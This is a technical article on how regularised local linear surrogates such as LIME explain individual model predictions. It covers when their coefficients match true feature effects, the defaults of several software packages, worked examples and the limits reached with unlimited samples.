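# Regularised linear surrogates for explaining individual predictions, and when they recover true feature effects

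## What is a local surrogate, and what would it mean for it to be right?

A local surrogate is a small, readable statistical model that approximates a large, opaque one near a single input. Analysts use its coefficients to explain one prediction at a time, by attributing the opaque model's output to the features of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations).

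A local surrogate is meant to explain a single prediction, such as the one behind a refused loan. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment record and returns a probability of default of 0.50, and the bank declines anyone above 0.20. The model may be an ensemble of a thousand decision trees, and the applicant could not learn from a printout of them why it scored her so badly. In the United States, the bank must still send her a notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of the rule, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal regulator withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule removed another part of the regulation,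 but creditors must still give reasons.

To produce such reasons with a surrogate, an analyst makes many altered copies of the application, queries the bank's model on each one, and fits a short formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the real application. If the formula has a large positive coefficient on missed payments and almost none on income, the notice will list missed payments. That helps the applicant only if the coefficient corresponds to something in the bank's model, and much of the difficulty is in defining what it should correspond to.

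### The parts and the objective

The bank's model is the *explained model*, written $f$. The analyst can query it but doesn't need to see how it works inside. The refused application is the *instance*, $x$, and each altered copy is a *perturbed sample*, $z$. The surrogate, $g$, usually works on simplified inputs, the *interpretable features* $z'$. These are often 0/1 flags, with 1 for a feature that keeps its value from the instance and 0 for one that has changed. The flags mark which words remain in a text, or which patches of similar pixels remain in a photograph. A removed feature is replaced by its *reference value*, such as a grey patch or the mean of the training set. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) lists "proxy" and "shadow" model as synonyms for a surrogate, while *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the source of the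 SHAP family of methods, uses "explanation model" for any interpretable approximation of the original model.

A linear surrogate adds up one contribution per feature:

$$g(z') = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z'_1 + \dots + \beta_d z'_d .$$

With 0/1 flags, the coefficient $\beta_j$ is how much the surrogate's output rises when feature $j$ goes from "changed" to "kept". In a generalised linear model, the same sum equals the predicted mean after a transformation called the *link function*. For a probability $p$, the usual link is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at $p = 0.50$ and goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1 and to minus infinity as $p$ approaches 0.

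Most implementations also penalise large coefficients when fitting the surrogate. A ridge penalty adds $\lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$ to the quantity being minimised, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. A lasso penalty adds $\lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$ instead, which sets some of them exactly to zero, so the explanation includes fewer features. In both, $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty.

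Ribeiro and colleagues put these pieces into one general objective. The explanation of the prediction at $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $G$ is the family of models simple enough to show to a person, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that falls as the sample $z$ moves away from the instance, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ under those weights, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates they choose a weighted squared error,

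$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

with $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the *bandwidth*, which sets how quickly the weight fades.

The objective leaves $\Omega$ open, and practice has filled the gap in several ways. The original paper forbids more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. Because nobody can solve that problem exactly at reasonable cost, it lets a lasso select $K$ features and then refits them by least squares without a penalty. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, report that ridge regression is LIME's default setting, and Hall describes surrogates with an ordinary lasso penalty. Two analysts who both report "a LIME explanation" may therefore have minimised different things. (The sampling and fitting steps have a section of their own, which follows this one.)

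Both halves of the idea predate 2016. Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained single classifications by perturbing inputs in 2010; Ribeiro and colleagues cite both. The closest ancestor is probably *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009). Some classifiers return only a label, without a probability, so Baehrens and colleagues trained a smoother classifier to reproduce the labels and took its derivative at the point of interest. That smoother classifier had to work over the whole input space, whereas LIME needs a good approximation only near one instance and also limits how many features a person has to read.

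### Four meanings of "true effect"

A claim that a surrogate found the true effect of a feature needs a definition of that effect, and the literature has at least four in use. They can disagree even about a model with nothing hidden in it. Take an invented credit model in which $d$ is the applicant's debts in tenths of annual income, $m$ is the number of missed payments, and the log-odds of default are

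$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + 0.5\,d + 1.0\,m .$$

The refused applicant has $d = 4$ and $m = 1$, which gives log-odds of 0 and $p = 0.50$. A typical applicant has $d = 2$ and $m = 0$. The table lists three answers to how much each feature counted.

| Sense of "effect" | Debts | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the probability at the instance | 0.125 per unit | 0.25 per unit |
| Fall in probability when the typical value replaces the applicant's | 0.23 | 0.23 |
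| Term in the log-odds | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Missed payments rank first by slope, debts rank first by term, and the two tie under replacement. The arithmetic is exact, so these differences are not due to estimation error.

The slope is the **gradient at the instance**, which is the vector of partial derivatives of the predicted probability. Baehrens and colleagues adopt this definition. The sign of each derivative shows whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the prediction. The size depends on units, so measuring debts in hundredths of income would make their slope a tenth as large. The slope also shrinks toward zero where the model is confident. An applicant with $d = 10$ and $m = 3$ has a default probability of 0.993 and a slope for missed payments below 0.01, although clearing all three missed payments would cut the probability by about 0.11. Ribeiro and colleagues also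 raise this objection to gradients.

Replacement measures the **average change in output when a feature is altered**. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) describes a version called local permutation importance, which replaces the instance's value for one feature with values from other data points, keeps the other features fixed, and averages the resulting changes. The result depends on which replacement values are used. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the official interpretation of the US lending rule illustrates this choice by offering two example methods for picking reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, but one uses the average of people who narrowly passed and the other uses the average of all applicants. The two methods could give different principal reasons for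 the same application.

The third sense is the **coefficient or additive term in a model whose formula is available**. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) defines an additive model as a sum $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$ of single-feature functions, so $f_j(x_j)$ is a natural candidate for feature $j$'s contribution. Logistic regression is additive on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues treat its log-odds terms $w_j x_j$ as the truth when they score explanations. A term differs from a coefficient because it also depends on the feature's value. In their small example, both features have the weight 0.422, but the instance has the values 1 and 0, so the terms are 0.422 and zero. A term of the form $w_j x_j$ also implicitly measures the feature from zero, which is why debts have the larger term in the last row of the table above. Measured from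 the typical applicant instead, both terms equal 1.0. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) applies the same kind of test to synthetic models whose terms may involve several features, after first matching the parts of the explanation to the parts of the model.

The last is the **feature's effect in the data or in the world**, meaning whether people with more missed payments default more often, or whether preventing a missed payment would prevent a default. A bank's model can ignore a feature that matters in this sense, or use one that is only correlated with the real cause. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that reading them causally requires assumptions that authors rarely state. Even without making causal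 claims, an analyst has to choose between changing a feature's value while holding the rest fixed and averaging the model's output over the people who share the known values. The two calculations agree in general only when the features are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues from two applications that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the intended use.

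A weaker target is to identify **which features the model uses at all**. The first published test of LIME measured this. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, then counted how many of those words appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME found over 90 per cent of them on average. This is good evidence that the surrogate found most of the features the model used, but the test did not measure whether it got the signs or sizes of their effects right. Because the score is recall, it also does not penalise wrongly named words when the model used fewer than ten.

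The choice among these meanings has practical consequences for the refused applicant. A notice meant to describe the factors scored must report an effect in the model, while one meant to help her do better next time must describe what would happen if she changed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of attributions does not settle this by itself, because the same numbers can be used to predict how the output will change, to rank the features, or to pick out the top few. Calling the list "faithful" adds no information until one of those readings is specified.

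### Fidelity, recovery and stability

People often confuse three properties when they call a surrogate good. *Local fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the explained model's outputs near the instance. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats it as an approximation loss for explanations that can simulate the model. An analyst can compute it without knowing the model's inner workings. *Recovery* is agreement between the surrogate's coefficients and a stated true effect. It comes in grades, from identifying the right features to getting their signs, order and sizes right. *Stability* is agreement between explanations of the same instance across repeated runs with fresh random samples.

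Fidelity and recovery are linked through the choice of perturbations. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an attribution vector $\phi$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

the expected squared gap between the change in output that the attributions predict for a perturbation $I$ and the change that occurs. If the perturbations are vanishingly small steps in one feature at a time, the vector with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If each perturbation instead sets one feature to zero, the best vector, multiplied by the feature values, gives the drop in output from removing each feature. A fidelity score thus has a definition of the true effect built into it, whether or not the analyst chose one.

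Stability is the easiest of the three to achieve trivially. A surrogate that always returns the same constant, with every coefficient at zero, is perfectly stable but recovers none of the model's effects. Yeh and colleagues make the same point about a related property, an explanation's sensitivity to small changes in the input, whose optimum they call "a vacuous constant explanation". All-zero coefficients can still be correct for a particular instance. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* explains a spam filter's verdict on the comment "PSY is a good guy", finds that deleting any of the words leaves the predicted class unchanged, and obtains zero for each word it lists. Instability, however, is a warning sign. The chapter reports that repeating the sampling can change the explanation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that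 users should not overlook.

In an example from Garreau and von Luxburg, the surrogate is stable and achieves some recovery but lacks fidelity. The model being explained is $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, which ignores eight further features. Over 20 runs of 10,000 samples, the coefficients settled around 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second, and near zero for the rest. The surrogate therefore consistently found the right features with the right signs, but its output at the instance clearly differed from the model's, and more samples would not have closed the gap. The sizes 11.4 and −4.1 are wrong as estimates of the gradient, since the two slopes are equal in magnitude. They might still be reasonable as measures of what happens when a feature changes, because that effect also depends on how far the instance's values lie from the values that replace them.

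Hall simulated data from a known rule with four relevant features and eight noise features, trained a boosted tree model on it, and fitted lasso surrogates at three instances. At the instance with a high prediction, the surrogate returned 0.86, close to the model's 0.82. But it explained only 40 per cent of the variance in the model's outputs over the neighbourhood, and it gave the largest credit to a noise feature. That credit is wrong about the data, but it may be right about the model, because Hall leaves open whether the surrogate erred or the tree model had itself learned to use the noise.

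High fidelity does not guarantee recovery either. Suppose a bank's model uses total debts but not the card balance, and every perturbed sample changes the two together. One surrogate puts all the weight on debts, another puts it all on the card balance, and a third splits it evenly. All three produce the same output on every sample, so they have the same fidelity, and software that always breaks the tie the same way will also look stable.

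## How is a local surrogate fitted?

In the card-balance example, every perturbed sample changed two features together, so no regression could have separated their effects. The analyst controls how the samples are generated, as well as the distance measure, the bandwidth, the penalty and the number of features in the explanation. If the analyst sets none of these, the software uses its defaults, which differ between packages and between tables, text and images.

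### The procedure

LIME and related methods follow the same seven steps. The inputs are the model $f$ being explained, the instance $x$, the number of samples $n$, a bandwidth and a maximum number of features $K$.

1. Choose $d$ interpretable features, usually 0/1 flags that all equal 1 at the instance.
2. Draw $n$ rows of flags at random, with the instance itself as the first row, and turn each row $z'_i$ into a full input $z_i$ by changing whatever has the flag 0.
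3. Query the explained model on each $z_i$ and store the output $y_i = f(z_i)$. For a classifier, this is the probability of the class in question.
4. Compute each row's distance $D_i$ from the instance and convert it into a weight $\pi_i$.
5. Select a set $S$ of at most $K$ features.
6. Fit a weighted ridge regression on the selected features, which means minimising
$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j\in S}\beta_j z'_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j^2 .$$
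7. Report the coefficients, with the largest absolute value first.

Only step 3 uses the model being explained, so an analyst who saves its outputs can repeat steps 4 to 7 with a different bandwidth or penalty without querying the model again.

The Python package by LIME's authors handles steps 4 to 7 in much the same way for every type of data, as the copy of its repository on uithub shows. The weight in the code is

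$$\pi_i = \sqrt{\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{w^2}\right)} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

where $w$ is the setting called "kernel width". The formula of Ribeiro and colleagues has no square root, so a bandwidth $\sigma$ in their notation corresponds to $w = \sigma/\sqrt{2}$ in the software. Anyone who copies a value from one to the other without converting it gets a different neighbourhood.

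The software departs furthest from the original paper in step 5. Ribeiro and colleagues selected features with a lasso, but the package offers the lasso only as an option. Its default mode, "auto", chooses a method according to $K$. For $K$ up to 6 it uses forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the weighted $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate explains. For larger $K$ it fits all the features at once with a ridge constant of 0.01, multiplies each coefficient by the instance's value for that feature, and keeps the $K$ largest products in absolute value. With flags, the instance's values are all 1, so the features are ranked by the absolute size of their coefficients. With ordinary numerical features, a value near zero lowers a feature's rank even if its coefficient is large. Because the method changes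 between $K = 6$ and $K = 7$, a seven-feature explanation may not contain all the features in the six-feature explanation.

The package then refits the surrogate on the selected features with a ridge constant of 1, whereas the original paper used least squares without a penalty. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, this penalty has very little effect with thousands of samples and the usual bandwidths.

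Besides the coefficients, the package returns the intercept, the weighted $R^2$ and the surrogate's prediction at the instance. The package computes $R^2$ on the same samples it used to fit the regression, so it does not measure how well the surrogate predicts fresh perturbations. A low value still suggests that no linear formula describes the sampled neighbourhood well.

A post in the repository gives an example of how to read the coefficients. The explained model is a random forest of 500 trees that sorts newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity, and it gives one message a probability of 0.57 for atheism. The surrogate's coefficients for "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message header, are 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both words should lower the probability to about $0.57 - 0.14 - 0.12 = 0.31$. According to the post, the forest's output comes close to this. The check covers one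 pair of deletions in one message, but any user can repeat it with a single query.

### Tables: quartile bins

A numerical column has no obvious "off" state, so the package constructs one from the training data. It splits each column at its quartiles into four bins and records the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin. To perturb a column, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, truncated at the bin's edges. The flag is 1 if the value comes from the same bin as the instance's value, and 0 otherwise. For a categorical column, the package draws each category with probability equal to its frequency in the training data and sets the flag to 1 if the category matches the instance's, and 0 otherwise.

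The refused loan applicant's debts were 4 tenths of her annual income. If the quartiles of debt among the bank's customers are 1, 2 and 3.5 tenths, her value lies in the top bin, and the explanation will label the feature "debts > 3.50". A perturbed sample with debts of 6 counts as "kept" and one with debts of 3.4 counts as "changed", although 3.4 is much closer to her real figure. The coefficient therefore compares the top quarter of customers with everyone else, and is not a slope per unit of debt.

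Sampling can also produce fractional values for counts such as missed payments. If at least half of the customers have missed none and the third quartile is 1, the first two cut points are both 0, and the package merges them, leaving three bins. The top bin holds everyone with more than one missed payment. A truncated normal draw from that bin can produce 2.4 missed payments, and the package will query the bank's model with that value unless the analyst has declared the column categorical.

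*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* points out two properties of this sampling. The draws depend on the instance only through its bins, so two applicants who share every bin get samples from the same distribution. The columns are also sampled independently, even if they are strongly correlated in the training data. Each flag equals 1 with probability 1/4, so with ten columns a typical sample shares two or three bins with the instance, and the chance that it shares all ten is about one in a million. The default 5,000 samples will therefore almost certainly include no other point from the instance's own box. The surrogate is local mainly because of the weights, which depend on the bandwidth.

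Sources disagree about LIME's default bandwidth for tables. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$. LIME's online documentation gives it as the square root of the number of columns, times 0.75, which is $0.75\sqrt{d}$. Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a third-party copy of the source file, contains the same wording, and Molnar's chapter *LIME* describes the code in the same way. The evidence therefore favours $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which for ten columns is 2.37 instead of 2.74. The theorems in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* hold for any positive bandwidth, so the discrepancy does not affect them, but it would affect an attempt to reproduce the package's output from the published formula.

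Under either version, the weights are fairly flat. With flags, the squared Euclidean distance is simply the number of bins that differ. A sample that differs from the instance in all $d$ bins gets the weight

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{2 \times 0.75^2\, d}\right) = e^{-0.889} \approx 0.41,$$

and $d$ cancels, so this holds for a table of any width. The version with 0.75 under the root gives 0.51. The least similar sample possible therefore counts about two fifths as much as the instance itself, which is a generous notion of a neighbourhood. (How much the choice matters for the coefficients is the subject of a later section.)

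An analyst can also turn the bins off. The package then draws each numerical column from a normal distribution with that column's mean and standard deviation in the training data. These draws centre on the average customer unless the analyst switches on `sample_around_instance`, which centres them on the applicant. Molnar regards sampling around the centre of the data as problematic, but he notes that samples spread over the whole data set are more likely to receive different predictions. The surrogate cannot learn anything from the predictions unless they vary. The maintainers seem to consider the matter open, because the repository's list of tasks for contributors includes better alternatives to binning and better ways to sample around a point.

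### Text and images: deletion and masking

For text, the interpretable features are the distinct words in the document, and changing a feature means deleting that word. For each sample, the package draws a random number between one and the number of distinct words, then deletes every occurrence of that many randomly chosen words. Some samples therefore lose a single distinct word, and a few lose the entire text. If the explained model uses word order, the user can switch to a mode that treats each position separately and replaces deleted words with a placeholder, so that the remaining words stay in place.

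Molnar explains a spam filter's prediction for the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". The filter, a deep decision tree, assigns the comment a spam probability of 0.99. In the five altered copies that Molnar prints, the probability stays at 0.99 when "channel!" is present and falls to 0.17 when it is absent, regardless of which other words are missing. The surrogate gives "channel!" a coefficient of 6.18 and the other listed words zero, so in this case it correctly identifies the word that changes the prediction in the printed copies.

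For text, distance is the cosine distance between the row of flags and a row of ones. If a fraction $q$ of the words remains, this distance equals $1 - \sqrt{q}$. The package multiplies it by 100 and uses a bandwidth of 25. A copy missing half its words gets a weight of 0.50, and one missing nine words in ten gets 0.02, so distant copies count for much less for text than for tables.

For images, the package runs the quickshift segmentation algorithm, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions. Each region is one interpretable feature. Every sample keeps or masks each region with equal probability, and the reference value of a masked region is its own average colour. The description in the code refers to the average colour of the whole image, but the code averages within each region. A patch of clear sky hardly changes when its average colour replaces it, so it will probably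 receive little credit whether or not the model relies on it. The user can choose a fixed colour, such as grey, for masked regions instead.

Images also use the cosine distance, but without the factor of 100 and with a bandwidth of 0.25, so the weights are the same function of the fraction kept as in text. The image sampler, however, keeps or masks each region with equal probability. With 50 regions, more than 95 per cent of the samples keep between 18 and 32 regions, and their weights lie between about 0.28 and 0.73. Samples with only one or two masked regions almost never occur, whereas the text sampler routinely masks only one or two words.

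The package uses one batch of masked images to fit a separate surrogate for each of the five most probable labels, each fitted to that label's column of the model's output. In an example in Molnar's chapter, a network assigns a photograph of bread in a bowl a probability of 0.77 for "Bagel" and 0.04 for "Strawberry", and each label gets its own map of the regions that raise or lower its probability. By default, the package's display function shows only the five regions with the largest positive coefficients, so it leaves out evidence against the label.

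The main defaults are as follows.

| Setting | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag equals 1 when | value is in the instance's bin | word is present | region is unmasked |
| Samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine × 100 | cosine |
| Bandwidth $w$ | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum features $K$ | 10 | 10 | 100,000 (in effect, all) |
| Selection mode | auto | auto | auto |
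| Final ridge constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since the default $K$ exceeds six in every column, "auto" means the ranking by ridge coefficients unless the user asks for a shorter explanation.

### Other implementations

Some libraries call the original code, but not always with its default settings. InterpretML's LIME for tables passes the user's settings to the Python package, so it keeps the defaults above unless the user changes them. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* also wraps the original explainer for tables but sets the bandwidth to 25, LIME's default for text, where distances run up to 100. With ten binned columns, the distance cannot exceed $\sqrt{10}$, so even the least similar sample would get a weight of 0.99, and the fit would be almost unweighted.

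Xplique, a library from DEEL, has its own LIME class. It uses 150 samples, a ridge constant of 2, Euclidean distance and a bandwidth of 45. Relative to the number of samples, its penalty is about 13 times as strong as the original package's penalty for images. Its bandwidth is not comparable to the original's 0.25 because the two use different distances.

At least three R packages fit local surrogates, and they differ from the first step. R Project's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2022), the manual for the package `lime`, describes it as a port of the Python package. The port has the same weight function and switch at six features, but it fits the final regression with a different library, glmnet, and a ridge constant of $2/n$. This constant is on a different scale from Python's constant of 1 because glmnet averages the squared error over the samples instead of summing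 it. The port also stops with an error if every perturbed sample has a weight of zero, which can happen when the bandwidth is very small.

According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the other two R packages handle numerical features differently from `lime`, since `localModel` chooses its bins separately for each instance and `iml` does not use bins. For the loan applicant, `lime` with quartile bins would report the contrast between the top quarter of debtors and the rest, while a surrogate without bins would report a slope per unit of debt. These are different quantities, so a difference between them would not show that either result was wrong.

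Weighting and reporting also vary. Molnar's spam example weights each copy by the proportion of words that remain, so a seven-word text that has lost one word gets 0.86, while the Python package would give it 0.96. His coefficient of 6.18 for "channel!" matches the difference in log-odds between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.17. It cannot be a difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1. In his penguin example, the chart shows each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, rather than the coefficient alone. To know what a published explanation measured, a reader needs the package, its version and every setting that differs from the defaults.

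### A running example

A model small enough to solve by hand makes it possible to follow the effect of each choice separately. Let an input have five flags, and let the explained model be

$$f(z) = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.3\,z_3 z_4 .$$

The flags could mark five words in a message, with $f$ as a spam score between 0 and 1. The first two words add to the score independently. The third and fourth together add 0.3, but only when both are present, as the two halves of a phrase might. The fifth has no effect. The instance is the complete message, with all flags at 1, so the prediction to explain is $f = 1$.

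Five flags have only $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so the analyst can query all of them and no randomness remains. (With 30 flags there would be over a billion, which is why the software samples.) The simplest surrogate gives all 32 combinations the same weight, keeps every feature and uses no penalty. Least squares then yields

$$g(z) = -0.075 + 0.5\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.15\,z_3 + 0.15\,z_4 + 0\,z_5 .$$

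The surrogate reproduces the terms for $z_1$ and $z_2$ exactly and gives the unused fifth flag a weight of zero. Its errors come entirely from the product, which a sum of single-flag terms cannot represent. The table compares the two for each combination of $z_3$ and $z_4$.

| $z_3$ | $z_4$ | Model: $0.3\,z_3z_4$ | Surrogate: $0.15\,z_3 + 0.15\,z_4 - 0.075$ | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
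| 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.225 | +0.075 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.075 | +0.075 |

The last column also confirms that this is the least-squares solution. The errors add up to zero over the whole table, over the rows with $z_3 = 1$ and over the rows with $z_4 = 1$, and these are the conditions that a least-squares fit must satisfy. (The 32 combinations repeat this table eight times, once for each setting of the other three flags.)

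For the instance being explained, the surrogate predicts 0.925 and the model predicts 1. The surrogate's $R^2$ over all 32 combinations is 0.94, which most users would consider good. If the sender deletes only the third word, the model's score falls by 0.30, twice the word's coefficient of 0.15. If she deletes the third and fourth words together, the score also falls by 0.30, which equals the sum of their coefficients. Whether 0.15 is the true effect of the third word depends on which of these changes the explanation is meant to predict.

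Feature selection also distorts the explanation. With $K = 3$, forward selection picks $z_1$ and then $z_2$, after which $z_3$ and $z_4$ tie for the last place. The Python code keeps the first of two equal candidates, so in exact arithmetic the explanation would list the third word with 0.15 and omit the fourth, although the two have identical effects in the model. The intercept rises to zero and the prediction at the instance falls to 0.85. With random samples instead of the full set of 32, chance differences would break the tie, and a second run could list the fourth word instead of the third.

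## What do the coefficients measure when samples are unlimited?

Chance differences between runs shrink as the number of samples grows. With unlimited samples, no penalty and no feature selection, least squares converges to one fixed set of coefficients. If the sampler sets each 0/1 flag independently, each of these coefficients has a simple meaning, however complicated the model being explained is.

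### A difference between two averages

Suppose the sampler keeps flag $z_j$ with probability $q_j$, independently of the other flags, and every sample has the same weight. In a regression on several features, the slopes normally depend on how the features vary together. Independent flags do not vary together, so each slope is just one covariance divided by one variance:

$$\beta_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_j, f)}{\operatorname{Var}(z_j)} .$$

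Let $m_1$ be the model's mean output over samples with the flag on, and $m_0$ its mean output over samples with the flag off. The overall mean is $q_j m_1 + (1-q_j) m_0$, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z_j, f) = q_j m_1 - q_j\bigl(q_j m_1 + (1-q_j) m_0\bigr) = q_j(1-q_j)(m_1 - m_0).$$

The variance of a 0/1 flag is $q_j(1-q_j)$, which cancels, leaving

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0].$$

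The coefficient is the model's mean output with the feature on minus its mean output with the feature off. The derivation does not assume that the model is linear or that the surrogate fits well, so this holds even when the surrogate has a low $R^2$.

This is close to the second sense of "true effect" in the opening section, the average change in output when a feature is altered. In that definition the other features keep the instance's values, but here they also vary at random. The coefficient therefore describes a feature's average effect over the whole sampled neighbourhood, which can differ greatly from the effect of changing only that feature in the instance.

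In the running example, $f(z) = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.3\,z_3z_4$. If the sampler keeps each word with probability $q$, the first two coefficients are 0.5 and 0.2 for any $q$. When the third word is present, the phrase $z_3z_4$ is complete in a fraction $q$ of those samples, so it adds $0.3q$ on average. When the third word is absent, the phrase adds nothing. The third word's coefficient is therefore $0.3q$, and by symmetry so is the fourth's.

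| $q$ | Credit for $z_1$ | Credit for $z_2$ | Credit for $z_3$ and $z_4$, each | Surrogate's output at the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.757 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.831 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.925 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.270 | 0.997 |

The row for $q = 0.50$ reproduces the fit to all 32 combinations. As $q$ approaches 1, the credit for the third word approaches 0.3, the drop in the score when the sender deletes only that word. As $q$ approaches 0, the credit approaches 0, the rise in the score when she adds only that word to an empty message. The third word ranks above the second when $q$ exceeds two thirds and below it otherwise, even though the model does not change.

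A more extreme case is exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two flags is on and 0 otherwise:

$$f(z) = z_1 + z_2 - 2z_1z_2 .$$

With the first flag on, the output is 1 only if the second is off, which happens with probability $1-q$. With the first flag off, the output is 1 with probability $q$. Each coefficient is therefore $1 - 2q$, which equals 0.5 when $q = 1/4$, zero when $q = 1/2$ and −0.5 when $q = 3/4$. At $q = 1/2$ the surrogate is the constant 0.5, so neither feature appears in the explanation, although the two features determine the output completely and switching either one always changes it. $R^2$ is also zero in this case, which warns the user. But if the model adds this function to several strong linear terms, $R^2$ can be high while the two features are still missing from the explanation.

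### Continuous features: the average gradient

Instead of using flags, an analyst can add Gaussian noise to the instance's numerical features and regress the model's outputs on the raw values. The least-squares slopes are then the model's gradient averaged over the noisy samples.

With one feature, let $a$ be a normal draw with mean $x$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and density $\varphi$. The slope is $\operatorname{Cov}(a, f(a))/\sigma^2$. The derivative of a normal density is $\varphi'(a) = -\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\varphi(a)$, so integration by parts gives

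$$\operatorname{Cov}(a, f(a)) = \int (a-x)\,f(a)\,\varphi(a)\,da = -\sigma^2\!\int f(a)\,\varphi'(a)\,da = \sigma^2\!\int f'(a)\,\varphi(a)\,da .$$

Dividing by $\sigma^2$ leaves $\mathbb{E}[f'(a)]$. Statisticians know this identity as Stein's lemma. For several features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it becomes

$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(a, f(a)) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] .$$

This version holds even if the noise in different features is correlated, because the regression divides out $\Sigma$. The result also keeps its form under Gaussian weights, because a Gaussian density multiplied by a Gaussian weight is proportional to another Gaussian density, possibly with a different centre and spread.

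The average gradient is close to the gradient at the instance only if the gradient changes little over a distance of about $\sigma$. For $f(a) = a^3$, the surrogate's slope at $x$ is $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$. At $x = 0$ the true gradient is zero, but the surrogate's slope is $3\sigma^2$ however many samples it uses.

Researchers had already proposed averaged gradients as a separate explanation method. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes making many slightly noisy copies of an image, computing the gradient for each, and averaging the resulting maps. The averaged maps were visibly cleaner. The paper conjectures that single maps look noisy because the gradient fluctuates over short distances, but allows that the improvement could have other causes, such as noise affecting different textures unevenly.

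Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME converge to the same values as the number of samples grows. Their variant, C-LIME, uses Gaussian samples centred on the instance, with no bins, distance weights or penalty. A user who can only query a model can therefore estimate what SmoothGrad computes from the model's gradients, but this takes more samples. The sample size that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of features itself for C-LIME. In the experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

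Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the limit changes gradually as the instance moves. If the model's gradient is never longer than $M$, the explanations of two instances at distance $r$ differ by at most $rM/(2\sigma)$, regardless of the number of features. This guarantees that similar applicants get similar explanations when $\sigma$ is not too small.

The theorem is worded to cover any function, but the step that brings in the gradient works only for functions without jumps. The output of a bank's model built from decision trees changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. SmoothGrad would return zero for every feature of such a model, but the regression would not, which makes the regression more useful for tree ensembles. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when debts pass 3.5 tenths of annual income, the applicant's debts are 4 tenths, and $\sigma = 1$. The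 regression's slope is then the normal density half a standard deviation from its centre, about 0.35 per tenth of annual income.

### The limit for LIME's quartile bins

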